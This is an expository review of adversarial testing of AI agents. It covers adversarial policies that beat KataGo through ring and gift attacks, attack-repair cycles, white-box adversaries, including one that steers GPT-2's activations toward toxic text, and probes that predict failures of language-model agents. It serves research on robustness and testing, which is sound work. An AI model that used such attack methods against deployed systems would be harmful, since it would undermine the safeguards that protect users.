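Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2019 with simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against each other. The humanoids were less capable than people, so it was unclear whether a highly skilled agent would have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a policy head and a value head with tree search, as AlphaZero does. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones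 by filling every empty point next to it.

The adversary could only play legal moves, but during training and play it had grey-box access to KataGo's network. Its own search tree made use of this access. At positions where it was the adversary's turn, the search chose the move c with the highest

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value of the positions explored after that move and π(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy gives it. N and N(c) count how much the search has explored from the current position and after the move, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has neglected. This is close to the ordinary method. At positions where it was KataGo's turn, however, the search drew a move from KataGo's policy head.

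The difference matters when the adversary considers setting a trap. Suppose only one reply lets KataGo escape, and its policy head gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search assumes the opponent looks for the best reply, so it would find the escape and reject the trap. In the adversary's search, the trap succeeds 95% of the time, so the adversary plays it.

This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. The adversary could also simulate KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of positions KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler version without search, which worked surprisingly well even when KataGo searched a lot.

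The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost every game against the finished program. It therefore trained against a series of KataGo versions, starting with a weak one and moving on to the next after winning more than half its games. After reaching the strongest network, it faced versions that searched more and more positions per move, up to 131,072. As in the humanoid search, weaker versions guided the search where the final agent could not. This was possible because KataGo's developers had published its entire training history.

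The experimenters' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Under the rules KataGo trained with, a game ends when both players pass. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, which kept that territory from counting, and KataGo passed without removing them. The experimenters then changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

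The researchers repeated the attack on the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary starts a small group of stones that seems doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, and captures all of it when KataGo fails to defend it. In one game, the adversary began the trap at move 20, and KataGo could still have escaped just before move 189 with a reply that someone who had played for a few months might find.

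The adversary won at every level of search they tried:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (corrected program) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (corrected program) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (original program) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million (original program) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (original program) | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million, it takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true figure could be from about 58% to 84%.

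The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that it exploits a flaw in KataGo rather than being a stronger Go player. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, already won 94% of its games against the corrected program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

The weakness also shows that testing weaker versions of an agent can miss flaws in the final one. The finished adversary did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against a very early one. This may be because the early version, like a human beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring. A failure predictor trained only on that version's games would probably have missed the weakness. The adversary found it by playing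 many successively stronger versions and adapting to each.

### What KataGo's value head reported

In games it lost to the ring attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A tester who looked for positions with a low value would have skipped almost all the positions leading up to the capture. In all 250 sampled games against the passing attack, KataGo's estimate after its last move was above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them.

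The adversary's value head was much more accurate than KataGo's. Near the end of these games, it gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning, and the actual win rate was 98.8%. Because one player's win is the other's loss, the adversary's value estimate also predicts KataGo's failures. The comparison supports the claim that a value function trained on failures ranks states better than the agent's own critic. But the adversary had trained on games like these and KataGo had not, so the difference comes from their training data rather than from what a value network can represent.

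KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning were still useful after the games. A sudden fall from 99% to almost zero marks a large value error, and a tester could scan thousands of recorded games for such falls without understanding Go. In some games, the estimate also swung back and forth before settling on a loss.

Wang and colleagues then looked inside the network for the cause. They made three pairs of boards that differed by only one or two stones. In each pair, one board had a complete ring and the other had a gap in it, but the same groups could survive and the best moves were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently in two of the three pairs. At layer 26, the activations in two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. These channels did not stand out when the researchers changed a stone on a board where the ring was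 already broken.

The same channels differed between the attacked network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. However, other differences between the networks began to grow several layers earlier, around layer 21, so the channels may be a result of the problem rather than its source. The researchers suggest editing the channels as a next step.

As with the coin in CoinRun, the internal analysis came after somebody had found the failure from outside. A tester could have compared KataGo's values on the paired boards without playing a game, but would first have needed to suspect that rings were a problem. The search required no such suspicion, and it found a weakness that nobody seems to have exploited before, although Go players had used KataGo since 2019. People could also understand the result. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then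 won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server without a computer's help.

### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won about 6% of its games against the new network without search, and none of 50 games when KataGo searched 32 positions per move. Wang and his co-workers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

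In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence. Each withstood the attacks it was designed for, but new or retrained adversaries beat all of them:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
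| Training on more positions, May 2024 network | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one in return. The rules forbid this capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

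In the nine rounds of attack and repair, the experimenters alternately trained the adversary and KataGo, each against the other's latest version. KataGo usually learned to beat the current adversary more than 95% of the time, but the final adversary found a new variation, using 26% as much computation as the defended program. To a person, the rings look much alike and are equally easy to defend. KataGo's network apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

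KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks misjudge large rings because they assess whether a group is safe by looking at small neighbourhoods. The transformer experiment tested this explanation. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might have avoided the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained one to about the level of top human players, but it was vulnerable to rings too. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. The researchers concluded that convolution was not the cause, and suggested that the way these programs train against themselves may be.

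A repair based on a wrong explanation would have required training a whole new Go program here. The search could find weaknesses without any explanation, but each repair protected mainly against attacks that somebody had already found. In the repeated rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

### When a search finds nothing

After a search that finds no failures, a tester can't tell whether the agent is safe or the search was too weak. The experiments contain several cases where a search came up empty, or nearly so, and a different or longer one then succeeded:

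- The reinforcement-learning driver had no collisions at 17–30 metres per second. At 17–35, the first collision came on average after 2,451 of the 2,500 training episodes. If the experimenters had stopped at 2,400, they might well have recorded no collisions there either.
- KataGo's corrected program beat the passing adversary in every game, but repeating the same method led to the ring attack.
- During the nine rounds of attack and repair, three of the adversaries won relatively few games against the version of KataGo they had trained to beat. The final adversary then beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier adversaries had got stuck, and that the defences only looked strong.
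- One adversary won 81% of its games against the last of these versions at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The final adversary won 42% at 65,536.

Unlike a guided search, random testing gives an upper limit on the natural failure rate when it finds no failures. If n random episodes all pass, the limit is about 3/n with 95% confidence. A tester can keep most of this benefit by starting half of the n episodes at random and using the other half for a guided search. If all the random episodes pass, the limit is about 6/n. A car maker could then report both an upper limit on the accident rate and the result of a deliberate search for accidents.

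This solution doesn't work for adversarial policies, because there is no natural distribution of opponents to draw from. Five hundred wins against one adversary are good evidence that the agent can beat that adversary, but very little evidence that it can beat the next one. The best a tester can do is report how much effort the failed searches took, for instance as a share of the computation used to train the agent. Tseng and colleagues use the computation needed for a successful attack as one of their measures of robustness. That figure depends on the search algorithm, and a better one could find the same attack with much less computation.

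Inspection could in principle help most when a search has found nothing, because a tester could look inside the agent for something to try next. In the Go experiments, nobody used the network's internals to predict a new variation of the ring attack before an adversary found it, though the channels at layer 26 would have been a natural place to start.

### How much does a search miss?

To find out how far to trust a search that finds no flaws, an experimenter could plant flaws in some agents and count how many the search finds. For example, the experimenter could leave one kind of bend out of a driving agent's training, or train a game-playing agent never to defend against one rare threat. Other agents would get ordinary training. The people running the search would have a fixed budget and would not know which agents had planted flaws.

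If the search found 30 out of 30 planted flaws, the experimenter could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of flaws of that kind. Suppose a tester then gives an agent a 50% chance of having such a flaw, and the search finds nothing. If the search catches 90% of such flaws, the chance drops to about 9%. If it catches only half, the chance drops to 33%, and the tester should keep looking. The planted flaws would have to vary in how rare they are and how many steps they take to exploit, because a search that catches the easy ones may miss something like the ring.

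An experimenter could also use the agents that passed the search to compare inspection with more searching. One group of testers would receive the agents' weights and try to find the remaining flaws, while another would run a second search with the same resources from a different starting point. Both groups should also get some agents without planted flaws, so that the experimenter can count false alarms. The second search is an important control because in Go a fresh or longer search often succeeded where an earlier one had failed. Only flaws that the inspectors find and the second search misses would show that understanding the agent adds something to a search from outside.

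## Does access to the agent's internals make the search cheaper?

The searches in the last section used little or no information from inside the agent. Finding out whether more access would make such a search more efficient requires running the same search with and without the agent's internals. Casper and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind. Other teams have used explanations of an agent to decide when to attack it, but most of those explanations need no internal access.

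### An adversary that receives its target's activations

Casper and colleagues used Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each side controls a team of eleven. An agent earns 1 point for a goal, loses 1 for conceding, and earns 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the field. They trained 20 target agents for 50 million steps each, half of them against a rule-based opponent and half against another trained agent. In the second half, they penalised randomness to make the targets' play more predictable.

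They then fixed the targets and trained four kinds of adversary against them with PPO, also for 50 million steps. Every adversary received the positions of the players and the ball. They differed in what else they received at each step:

| Extra information | Access needed | p-value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Black-box | |
| Action probabilities and value estimate | Grey-box | 0.00638 |
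| Activations of the last layer before the outputs | White-box | 0.00001 |
| All of these | White-box | 0.00002 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large an advantage over the control if the extra information made no difference. All three kinds of informed adversary learned faster than the control and ended with higher scores. The two kinds that received activations did as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million.

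The activations helped more than the action probabilities and value estimate, and adding those outputs to the activations brought no clear gain. This makes sense because the target computes both outputs from the activations, so an adversary that sees the activations can learn to work them out. However, the paper only tests whether each kind of adversary differs significantly from the control, not whether the kinds differ from each other.

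As explained earlier, the adversary's critic has to learn roughly the negative of the target's value estimate. Suppose the adversary is close to the goal, in a position from which it will score 80% of the time and concede on the counterattack 20% of the time. The position is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the adversary. If its untrained critic estimates 0, a goal makes the last action look better than average by 1, although most of that difference comes from the position. If the adversary can instead use the negative of the target's estimate of −0.6, a goal exceeds the estimate by only 0.4. The adversary's updates become less noisy, so it needs fewer episodes to learn which actions help.

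Casper and colleagues also fed the extra information into the adversary's last layer, so that a single weight near −1 would be enough for the reversal.

### What else could explain the saving

The adversary's network starts with random weights and has to learn what the positions on the field mean. The target's activations come from a network that has already spent 50 million steps learning this. The adversary may therefore save time because the activations describe the game well, not because they reveal the target's weaknesses. The activations of any other trained football agent might then help just as much, and an attacker with only black-box access could train such an agent. The paper reports no control for this, although with 20 targets available it would have been easy to give one target's adversary the activations of another target.

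The adversaries also receive the extra information during play, after their training is over. Both sides move at the same time, and the targets had learned to play predictably, so their action probabilities come close to giving away the next move. A striker who knew in advance which way the goalkeeper would dive would score against a very good goalkeeper. Some of the extra points may come from failures of this kind, which an opponent without access could not cause. A tester could check by training a second adversary to imitate the first from the game alone. If the imitator still wins, the weakness doesn't depend on access. (The adversary that beat KataGo also queried its target's policy during play.)

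Casper and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a small language model, to make it produce toxic text. The adversary changed the activations of one layer while the model read a short prompt, and a classifier scored the continuation. Some adversaries received only an encoding of the prompt, while others also received the model's activations. Those that received activations were ahead after 90,000 training steps (p = 0.00193), but the two groups did about equally well after 150,000. Both groups changed the activations, so the experiment tests whether reading them helps an attacker who can already change them. The changed activations might not match any that a real prompt could produce, so the attack doesn't show that a user could get the same text with a prompt.

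### Guiding an adversary with a saliency map

An ordinary adversary learns only from winning and losing. In 2021, Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a second aim, which is to change what the target does by changing what the target observes as little as possible. They added this term to the objective that PPO maximises:

λ · (‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖)

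Here o and a are the target's next observation and action, and ô and â are what they would be if the adversary acted differently. The weight λ depends on how much the target is reacting to the adversary at that step. To calculate it, they draw a gradient saliency map of the target's policy, keep only the inputs that describe the adversary, scaled by their saliency, and set all the other inputs to zero. If I is the largest resulting change in any part of the target's action, then

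λ = 1 / (1 + I)

If the target would act the same way on this reduced input, I is 0 and λ is 1. If the action changes by 3, λ drops to 0.25. The adversary therefore concentrates on moments when the target's action depends mostly on the adversary.

The method sounds as if it requires white-box access, but it doesn't. Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate the target's policy and another to predict its next observation, using only recorded games. They compared the method with ordinary PPO in two games, using eight random starting points for each. In the first game, one simulated humanoid tries to stop another from reaching a finish line:

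| | Ordinary adversary | Guided adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid game, final win rate | 50% | 60% |
| Humanoid game, steps to a 50% win rate | 20 million | 11 million |
| Pong, final win rate | 90% | 100% |
| Pong, steps to a 50% win rate | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

In the humanoid game, the adversary won about 50% of the time when λ was constant, about 40% when λ came from random saliency scores, and about 60% with each of three gradient methods. The timing information in the saliency map therefore seems to have helped.

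They then replaced the imitation with the target's actual policy network, and the win rates stayed about the same in both games. This is good evidence that a tester who can watch an agent for long enough may gain little from access to its network. The result is compatible with the football result because these adversaries used the network only to predict actions and draw saliency maps, and never received its activations. The targets were also small networks with two hidden layers, and a larger agent might be much harder to imitate.

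### Finding the steps that decide an episode

An attacker who can disturb an agent only briefly has to choose the right moment. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, another 2021 paper, learn the important steps from recorded episodes. A recurrent network summarises each step, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process turns the summaries into one number per step, f₁ to f_T, so that similar steps in similar episodes get similar numbers. The predicted result of the episode is then a weighted sum:

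y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weights show how important each step is. They are the same for every episode, so this version of the method suits games that start and unfold in much the same way. It needs the states, actions and rewards, but not the policy network or the value function.

To test the explanations, Guo and colleagues took 2,000 episodes that the agent had won, found the 30 steps that mattered most across them, and forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, 35 in the humanoid game and 43 in Kick-And-Defend, another game between two humanoids. The best of four other explanation methods reduced it by 30, 34 and 41 points, so the advantage was large only in Pong. None of those four methods used value estimates, because the researchers assumed that a tester would not have them.

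Two of their other experiments are closer to a search for natural failures. In the first, they replayed lost episodes up to the important steps and tried random actions there, ten times per episode. A win in one of these attempts is some evidence that the loss was avoidable, unless the win was luck. Storing the successful actions in a table for the agent to use raised its win rate by 1 to 3 points.

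In the second, a humanoid runner faced an adversarial policy that threw itself to the ground, which made the runner fall over. The researchers hid the adversary from the runner at the steps their method had marked in lost games. The runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points, compared with at most 25 when they used steps marked by another explanation method. This result supports the view that the runner lost because it reacted to the adversary's odd behaviour.

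Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, called the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent acts normally or at random. Training minimises

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. The mask also has to make the agent act randomly in at least a set share of steps, since it could otherwise achieve a perfect score by never interfering. The steps it leaves alone are the ones that matter. In Pong, these are the steps when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle. Over ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the originals by 5% on average and 15% at most.

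The mask needs the agent's observations and the ability to query its actions. The researchers compared it with two methods that do need value estimates. One picks the steps where the value estimate is largest in size. The other picks those with the largest value gap, the amount by which the best action's Q-value exceeds the average. Each method chose 10% of the steps for the agent to act randomly. The table gives the fall in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

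| Game | StateMask | Value gap | Size of value | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 36.2 | 0.4 | 63.0 |
| Humanoid game | 35.9 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 29.9 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 0.3 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 70.0 |

StateMask did the most damage in every game, but the value gap did 43% to 87% as much without any extra training, provided the tester has the agent's Q-values. In StarCraft II, the two methods' standard deviations were 7 and 14 points, so the difference there could easily be chance. Striking when the value was largest had almost no effect in Pong, although Kos and Song did a lot of damage there by altering images when the value was high. The usefulness of the value as a signal evidently depends on the agent and the kind of disturbance.

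Cheng and colleagues think value estimates do worse because they change little from one step to the next, which makes the decisive step hard to identify. Their own method can also miss two important steps if acting randomly at one gains as much reward as acting randomly at the other loses, because the total reward stays the same.

Like an attack timed by the action gap, all these attacks show where a forced error would hurt, not where the agent errs by itself. A small change, training the mask to maximise the reward, could make it more useful to a tester. Training would then favour steps where random actions increase the reward, and at those steps the agent's own action must have been worse than a random one. Cheng and colleagues tried this but rejected it because it gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained agents. A tester might find such a mask more interesting as a list of the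 agent's mistakes.

Training a mask is itself a reinforcement learning problem that takes many episodes, and later work has tried to make it more efficient. *RICE* (2024) trains the mask with ordinary PPO and a bonus for every step at which the mask interferes, then uses the most important states as additional starting points. *MAGIC-MASK*, a more recent extension to several cooperating agents, lists heavy computation among the original method's limitations.

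### Grouping states by their action values

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the agent's own estimates to organise a search for failures. Their tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly alter and recombine the most promising episodes, and a model to predict which episodes contain a failure. They count a failure only when the agent violates a stated requirement, such as avoiding collisions, regardless of the episode's reward.

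The prediction model would need a huge number of episodes if it had to learn about every state separately. STARLA therefore puts two states in the same group if

⌈Q(s₁,a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂,a) / d⌉ for every action a

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 0.5, the earlier Pong example with Q-values of 0.90, −0.30 and −1.00 becomes (2, 0, −2). A state with values of 0.95, −0.20 and −1.10 falls into the same group. The state with the ball far away, with values of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, becomes (2, 2, 2).

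Zolfagharian and colleagues call their approach "data-box" testing, which they define as requiring access only to the training data. But the approach uses Q-values from the trained agent, so unless those values were recorded, the tester has to query the agent's network, which is grey-box access.

They chose this grouping because it reflects how the agent perceives the states, but if the agent doesn't register a danger, it may give a safe state and a dangerous one the same Q-values, and the tool will treat them as the same. KataGo's estimates, for instance, often did not reflect that a ring was doomed until just before its capture. The prediction model might still identify a dangerous episode from the other states in it.

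STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes, for DQN agents in two simple control tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car. This shows that the whole tool works, but not that the Q-values were responsible. The same genetic search might also have beaten random testing if it had grouped states by the cart's position and speed instead of by Q-values.

### How fair are the comparisons?

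The methods differ in how much they take from the agent:

| Study | What the method takes from the agent | Games in the main comparison | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Outputs or activations during play | 1 | The same adversary without them |
| Wu and colleagues | Observations and actions | 2 | An ordinary adversary |
| Guo and colleagues | Recorded states, actions and rewards | 3 | Four other explanation methods |
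| Cheng and colleagues | Observations and answers to queries about its actions | 5 | Value gap, size of value, EDGE |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Q-values | 2 | Random testing |

Only the first and last studies use anything from the network beyond the agent's actions. The other three are better evidence that it helps to build a model of the agent, which a tester can also do without access to its internals.

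The football comparison used equal numbers of steps, and reading the activations took almost no extra computation because the target's network already runs to choose its moves. Saving steps matters more when each step takes longer. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need 52 days for 45 million steps, while a simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second would need 75 minutes. The total computation each method uses is harder to compare in the other studies. Wu and colleagues count steps in the game but not the computation for their two additional networks, and Cheng and colleagues let each method attack the same number of steps, regardless of how much training it took to choose them.

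The baselines may also be weaker than they could be. Wu and colleagues ran the ordinary adversary with its published settings but tried several distance measures for their own guided adversary. With one of these measures, the guided adversary did worse than the ordinary one in the humanoid game. The ordinary adversary also won less often than its inventors had reported, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the choice of random starting points.

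EDGE's results vary even more. In the humanoid game, it reduced the agent's win rate by 35.1 points in its own paper but by only 2.6 when Cheng and colleagues used it as a baseline, although the two teams shared several members. The attacks differed (30 steps in one, 10% of the steps in the other), but a difference this large makes the ranking of the methods less convincing. Neither team's main comparison of attacks includes one on randomly chosen steps.

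There is little independent replication. The workshop paper *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, reports the same football experiment as *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, so it doesn't count as a second result. Their results differ on whether access also helps to repair agents. In the workshop paper, simulated robots trained against white-box adversaries coped better with changes in mass and friction than those trained against black-box ones. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* found no clear improvement in the one robot task it used.

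The studies also don't establish whether access leads to new kinds of failure. The football adversaries with access ended with higher scores, so they did more than reach the same result sooner. But the comparison measured only points, and an adversary could score more by exploiting the same weakness more efficiently. It doesn't show whether the adversaries with access found weaknesses that the others had still not found after 50 million steps.

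### Changing only what the adversary receives

The football experiment needs only a few additions to settle most of this. An experimenter would train the same adversary with different extra inputs, using several games, the same number of steps and the same effort on tuning. The target's activations should be compared with these alternatives:

| Extra input | If it works as well as the target's activations |
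|---|---|
| Random numbers | The activations themselves contributed nothing. |
| Activations of another agent trained on the same game | The adversary needed a good description of the game. |
| Activations of a copy trained by watching the target | Black-box access is enough, given time to watch. |
| The target's action probabilities and value estimate | Grey-box access is enough. |

Training the other agent or the copy should count towards the search limit. After training, the experimenter should replace each adversary with an imitator that takes only the game as input, and count a weakness only if the imitator can still exploit it. The targets should have different planted flaws, so that the experimenter can record which flaws each adversary finds and after how many steps. If adversaries given the target's activations find the flaw in 80% of cases and those using the best alternative find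 it in 50%, about 40 targets per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

If every method eventually finds the same flaws and using the target's activations only saves steps, access would matter only where steps are slow or expensive. But if some flaws can be found only by using those activations, a developer who limits outside auditors to querying the agent prevents them from finding those flaws, however long they search.

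## Do these methods work on language-model agents?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from agents that play games or control simulated machines. A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as the solution to a maths problem or a command to a web browser. Casper and colleagues used GPT-2's activations, but only to help an attacker. Three studies from late 2026 are closer to what a tester needs, because they examine whether activations show that an agent is about to fail or where it went wrong.

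### A value estimate without a critic

In a language-model agent, the model is the policy. The state is all the text so far, including the instructions, the model's reasoning and anything a website or program has sent back. An action is the next token (a word or part of one) or a whole command. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, V(s) is the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from text s.

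Many developers train such models without a critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm reinforces or discourages each answer according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. The average replaces the critic as a baseline, but it doesn't estimate how promising a half-finished answer is.

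In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of unfinished answers with rollouts. They let the model continue several times from the same text and counted the successes. They used two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 36,000 mostly very hard maths problems. They cut each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 continuations from roughly every second step.

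A success rate of zero doesn't always mean that a solution is lost, because the model may correct its mistake later. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the best success rate from each step onwards:

V\*ₜ = max V(sᵤ) over all steps u ≥ t

In this invented example, the model's answer is wrong and the tester runs eight continuations from every step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
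| Successes out of 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The failing step is the first one at which the best rate is 0.1 or less, here step 5. The zero at step 3 doesn't count because the model recovered. If the best rate is already that low at step 0, the wrong answer is a "capability gap". If it stays above 0.1 to the end, the answer is a "near miss". All other wrong answers are lost solutions, which became unrecoverable partway through.

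This division resembles the one between avoidable and unavoidable failures. A single correct continuation is good evidence that the model could have avoided the failure, unless it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Fewer than half of the wrong answers were recoverable at the start. A better model might still have avoided the rest.

### How a probe can rank solutions well and still miss the failing step

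Running this many rollouts takes a lot of computation, so Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to predict the outcomes from the model's activations. They trained the value probe on the success rates at each step of wrong solutions that had been recoverable at the start. The probe is a small transformer with over 15 million parameters, which makes it far more flexible than the linear probes used on chess and Sokoban agents.

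For both models, the value probe's estimate at the last step with rollouts separated near misses from lost solutions with an AUROC of 0.91. This means a random near miss had a 91% chance of getting a higher value than a random lost solution, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experimenters then used the probe to locate the failing step in the larger model's lost solutions, counting a prediction as correct if it was at most two steps off. The probe got 42.9% right, compared with 50.3% for a length rule that ignores the activations and always picks a step the same fraction of the way through the solution. For the smaller model, they also trained a probe directly on the failing steps, and this probe did worse than the length rule in all ten runs (46.3% versus 46.9% on average).

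The two results are compatible because they depend on different estimates. The AUROC uses only the final estimate for each solution, where the two groups differ by definition, with a success rate above 0.1 for a near miss and at or below 0.1 for a lost solution. Suppose the true success rate of a 20-step solution falls to zero at step 12. If the probe's estimates decline slowly and drop below 0.1 only at step 17, the probe still ranks the solution correctly but places the failing step five steps too late. A length rule set to 75% would pick step 14, which counts as correct.

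Finding the failing step also requires every later estimate to be low, because the definition uses a maximum. If each of eight later estimates independently had a 10% chance of being too high, there would be a 57% chance that at least one made the predicted step too late. The length rule is also hard to beat, because failing steps usually come late. The median failing step in the larger model's solutions was three quarters of the way through.

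Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the main problem is noise in their rollouts, since a few continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For many solutions, they also read the last step's activations from an earlier position than intended. Another probe might therefore do better. But they did not test whether a method without access to activations could match the AUROC of 0.91, so even that good result doesn't show that a tester needs activations.

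Their confidence probe is more relevant for choosing which answers to check. It was trained only on whether each final answer was right, and its overall estimates were well calibrated. But when the larger model's answer was wrong, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right in 47% of near misses and 81% of lost solutions. A tester who checked only answers rated below 50% would therefore miss most of the lost solutions. KataGo's value head was similarly overconfident when its ring could no longer be saved.

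Another probe, trained partly on success rates, used the same activations but ranked lost solutions below near misses. So how a tester trains the probe affects what they learn from the activations. The confidence probe was only slightly better at predicting wrong answers than a program that used eleven simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work (for the larger model, an AUROC of 0.81 versus 0.77).

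### Finding the mistake in a team of agents

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, looked for mistakes made by language-model agents working on a shared task. A language-model judge reads the transcript of a failed run and has to name the earliest step that caused the failure. The study probes the judge's activations, not those of the agents that failed, so it concerns diagnosis after a failure.

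They used the Who&When benchmark, which contains short, automatically generated transcripts with an average of 9 steps and longer, hand-crafted ones with an average of 29. The judges were seven small open-weight models. For each step, a linear probe read the activations at the final token and gave the step a score, and the step with the highest score was the prediction. The table compares the largest of the small judges with the best results from prompting much larger models:

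| Method | Correct step, short transcripts | Correct step, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of three prompting methods | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 7B, grafting | 30.2% | 10.7% |
| Best large model, prompting only | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the small models encode which step went wrong but don't name it in their answers. Their evidence comes from an intervention called grafting. They first identify parts of the network (attention heads) that tend to attend to the failing step, and other parts that determine the answer. When the model judges a new transcript, they find the step that most of the first set attend to and steer the second set towards giving that step as the answer. Grafting outperformed the best prompting method for all seven models on both kinds of transcript.

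The comparison between probes and prompts is less convincing. The probes were trained on transcripts in which people had marked the failing step, while the prompted models were not. A probe may have learned where mistakes usually occur in this benchmark, or what they look like, without the judge having worked out the cause. Zheng and colleagues don't report results for a rule that picks a step by its position alone, which is the obvious control after the results on maths problems. They also trained probes at two places in every layer without saying how they chose which result to report. If they chose the best score on the test transcripts, that score would be too high.

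Even if the reported results are accurate, the probe found fewer of the failing steps than prompting the best large models did. A tester who can use one of those models has little reason to train a probe on a small one. A probe on the large model might do better still, but training one requires access to the model's activations, which most outside testers don't have.

### Web agents that click on things that aren't there

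Only the third study reads the activations of an agent while it acts in an outside environment. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, they gave it a list of the page's available actions and told it to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it tried to use a page element that was not on the list. On a car dealer's website, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the page did not offer.

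A linear probe could often predict an invalid action from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent wrote anything. It separated valid from invalid actions in new episodes with an AUROC of 0.80. The experimenters then tried to change the agent's choice by adding the probe's direction to the activations, a technique called steering, and by strengthening or weakening individual parts of the network that seemed to be involved.

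| Intervention | Invalid actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, original list format | 85.4% | 7% |
| Steering, same lists in another format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
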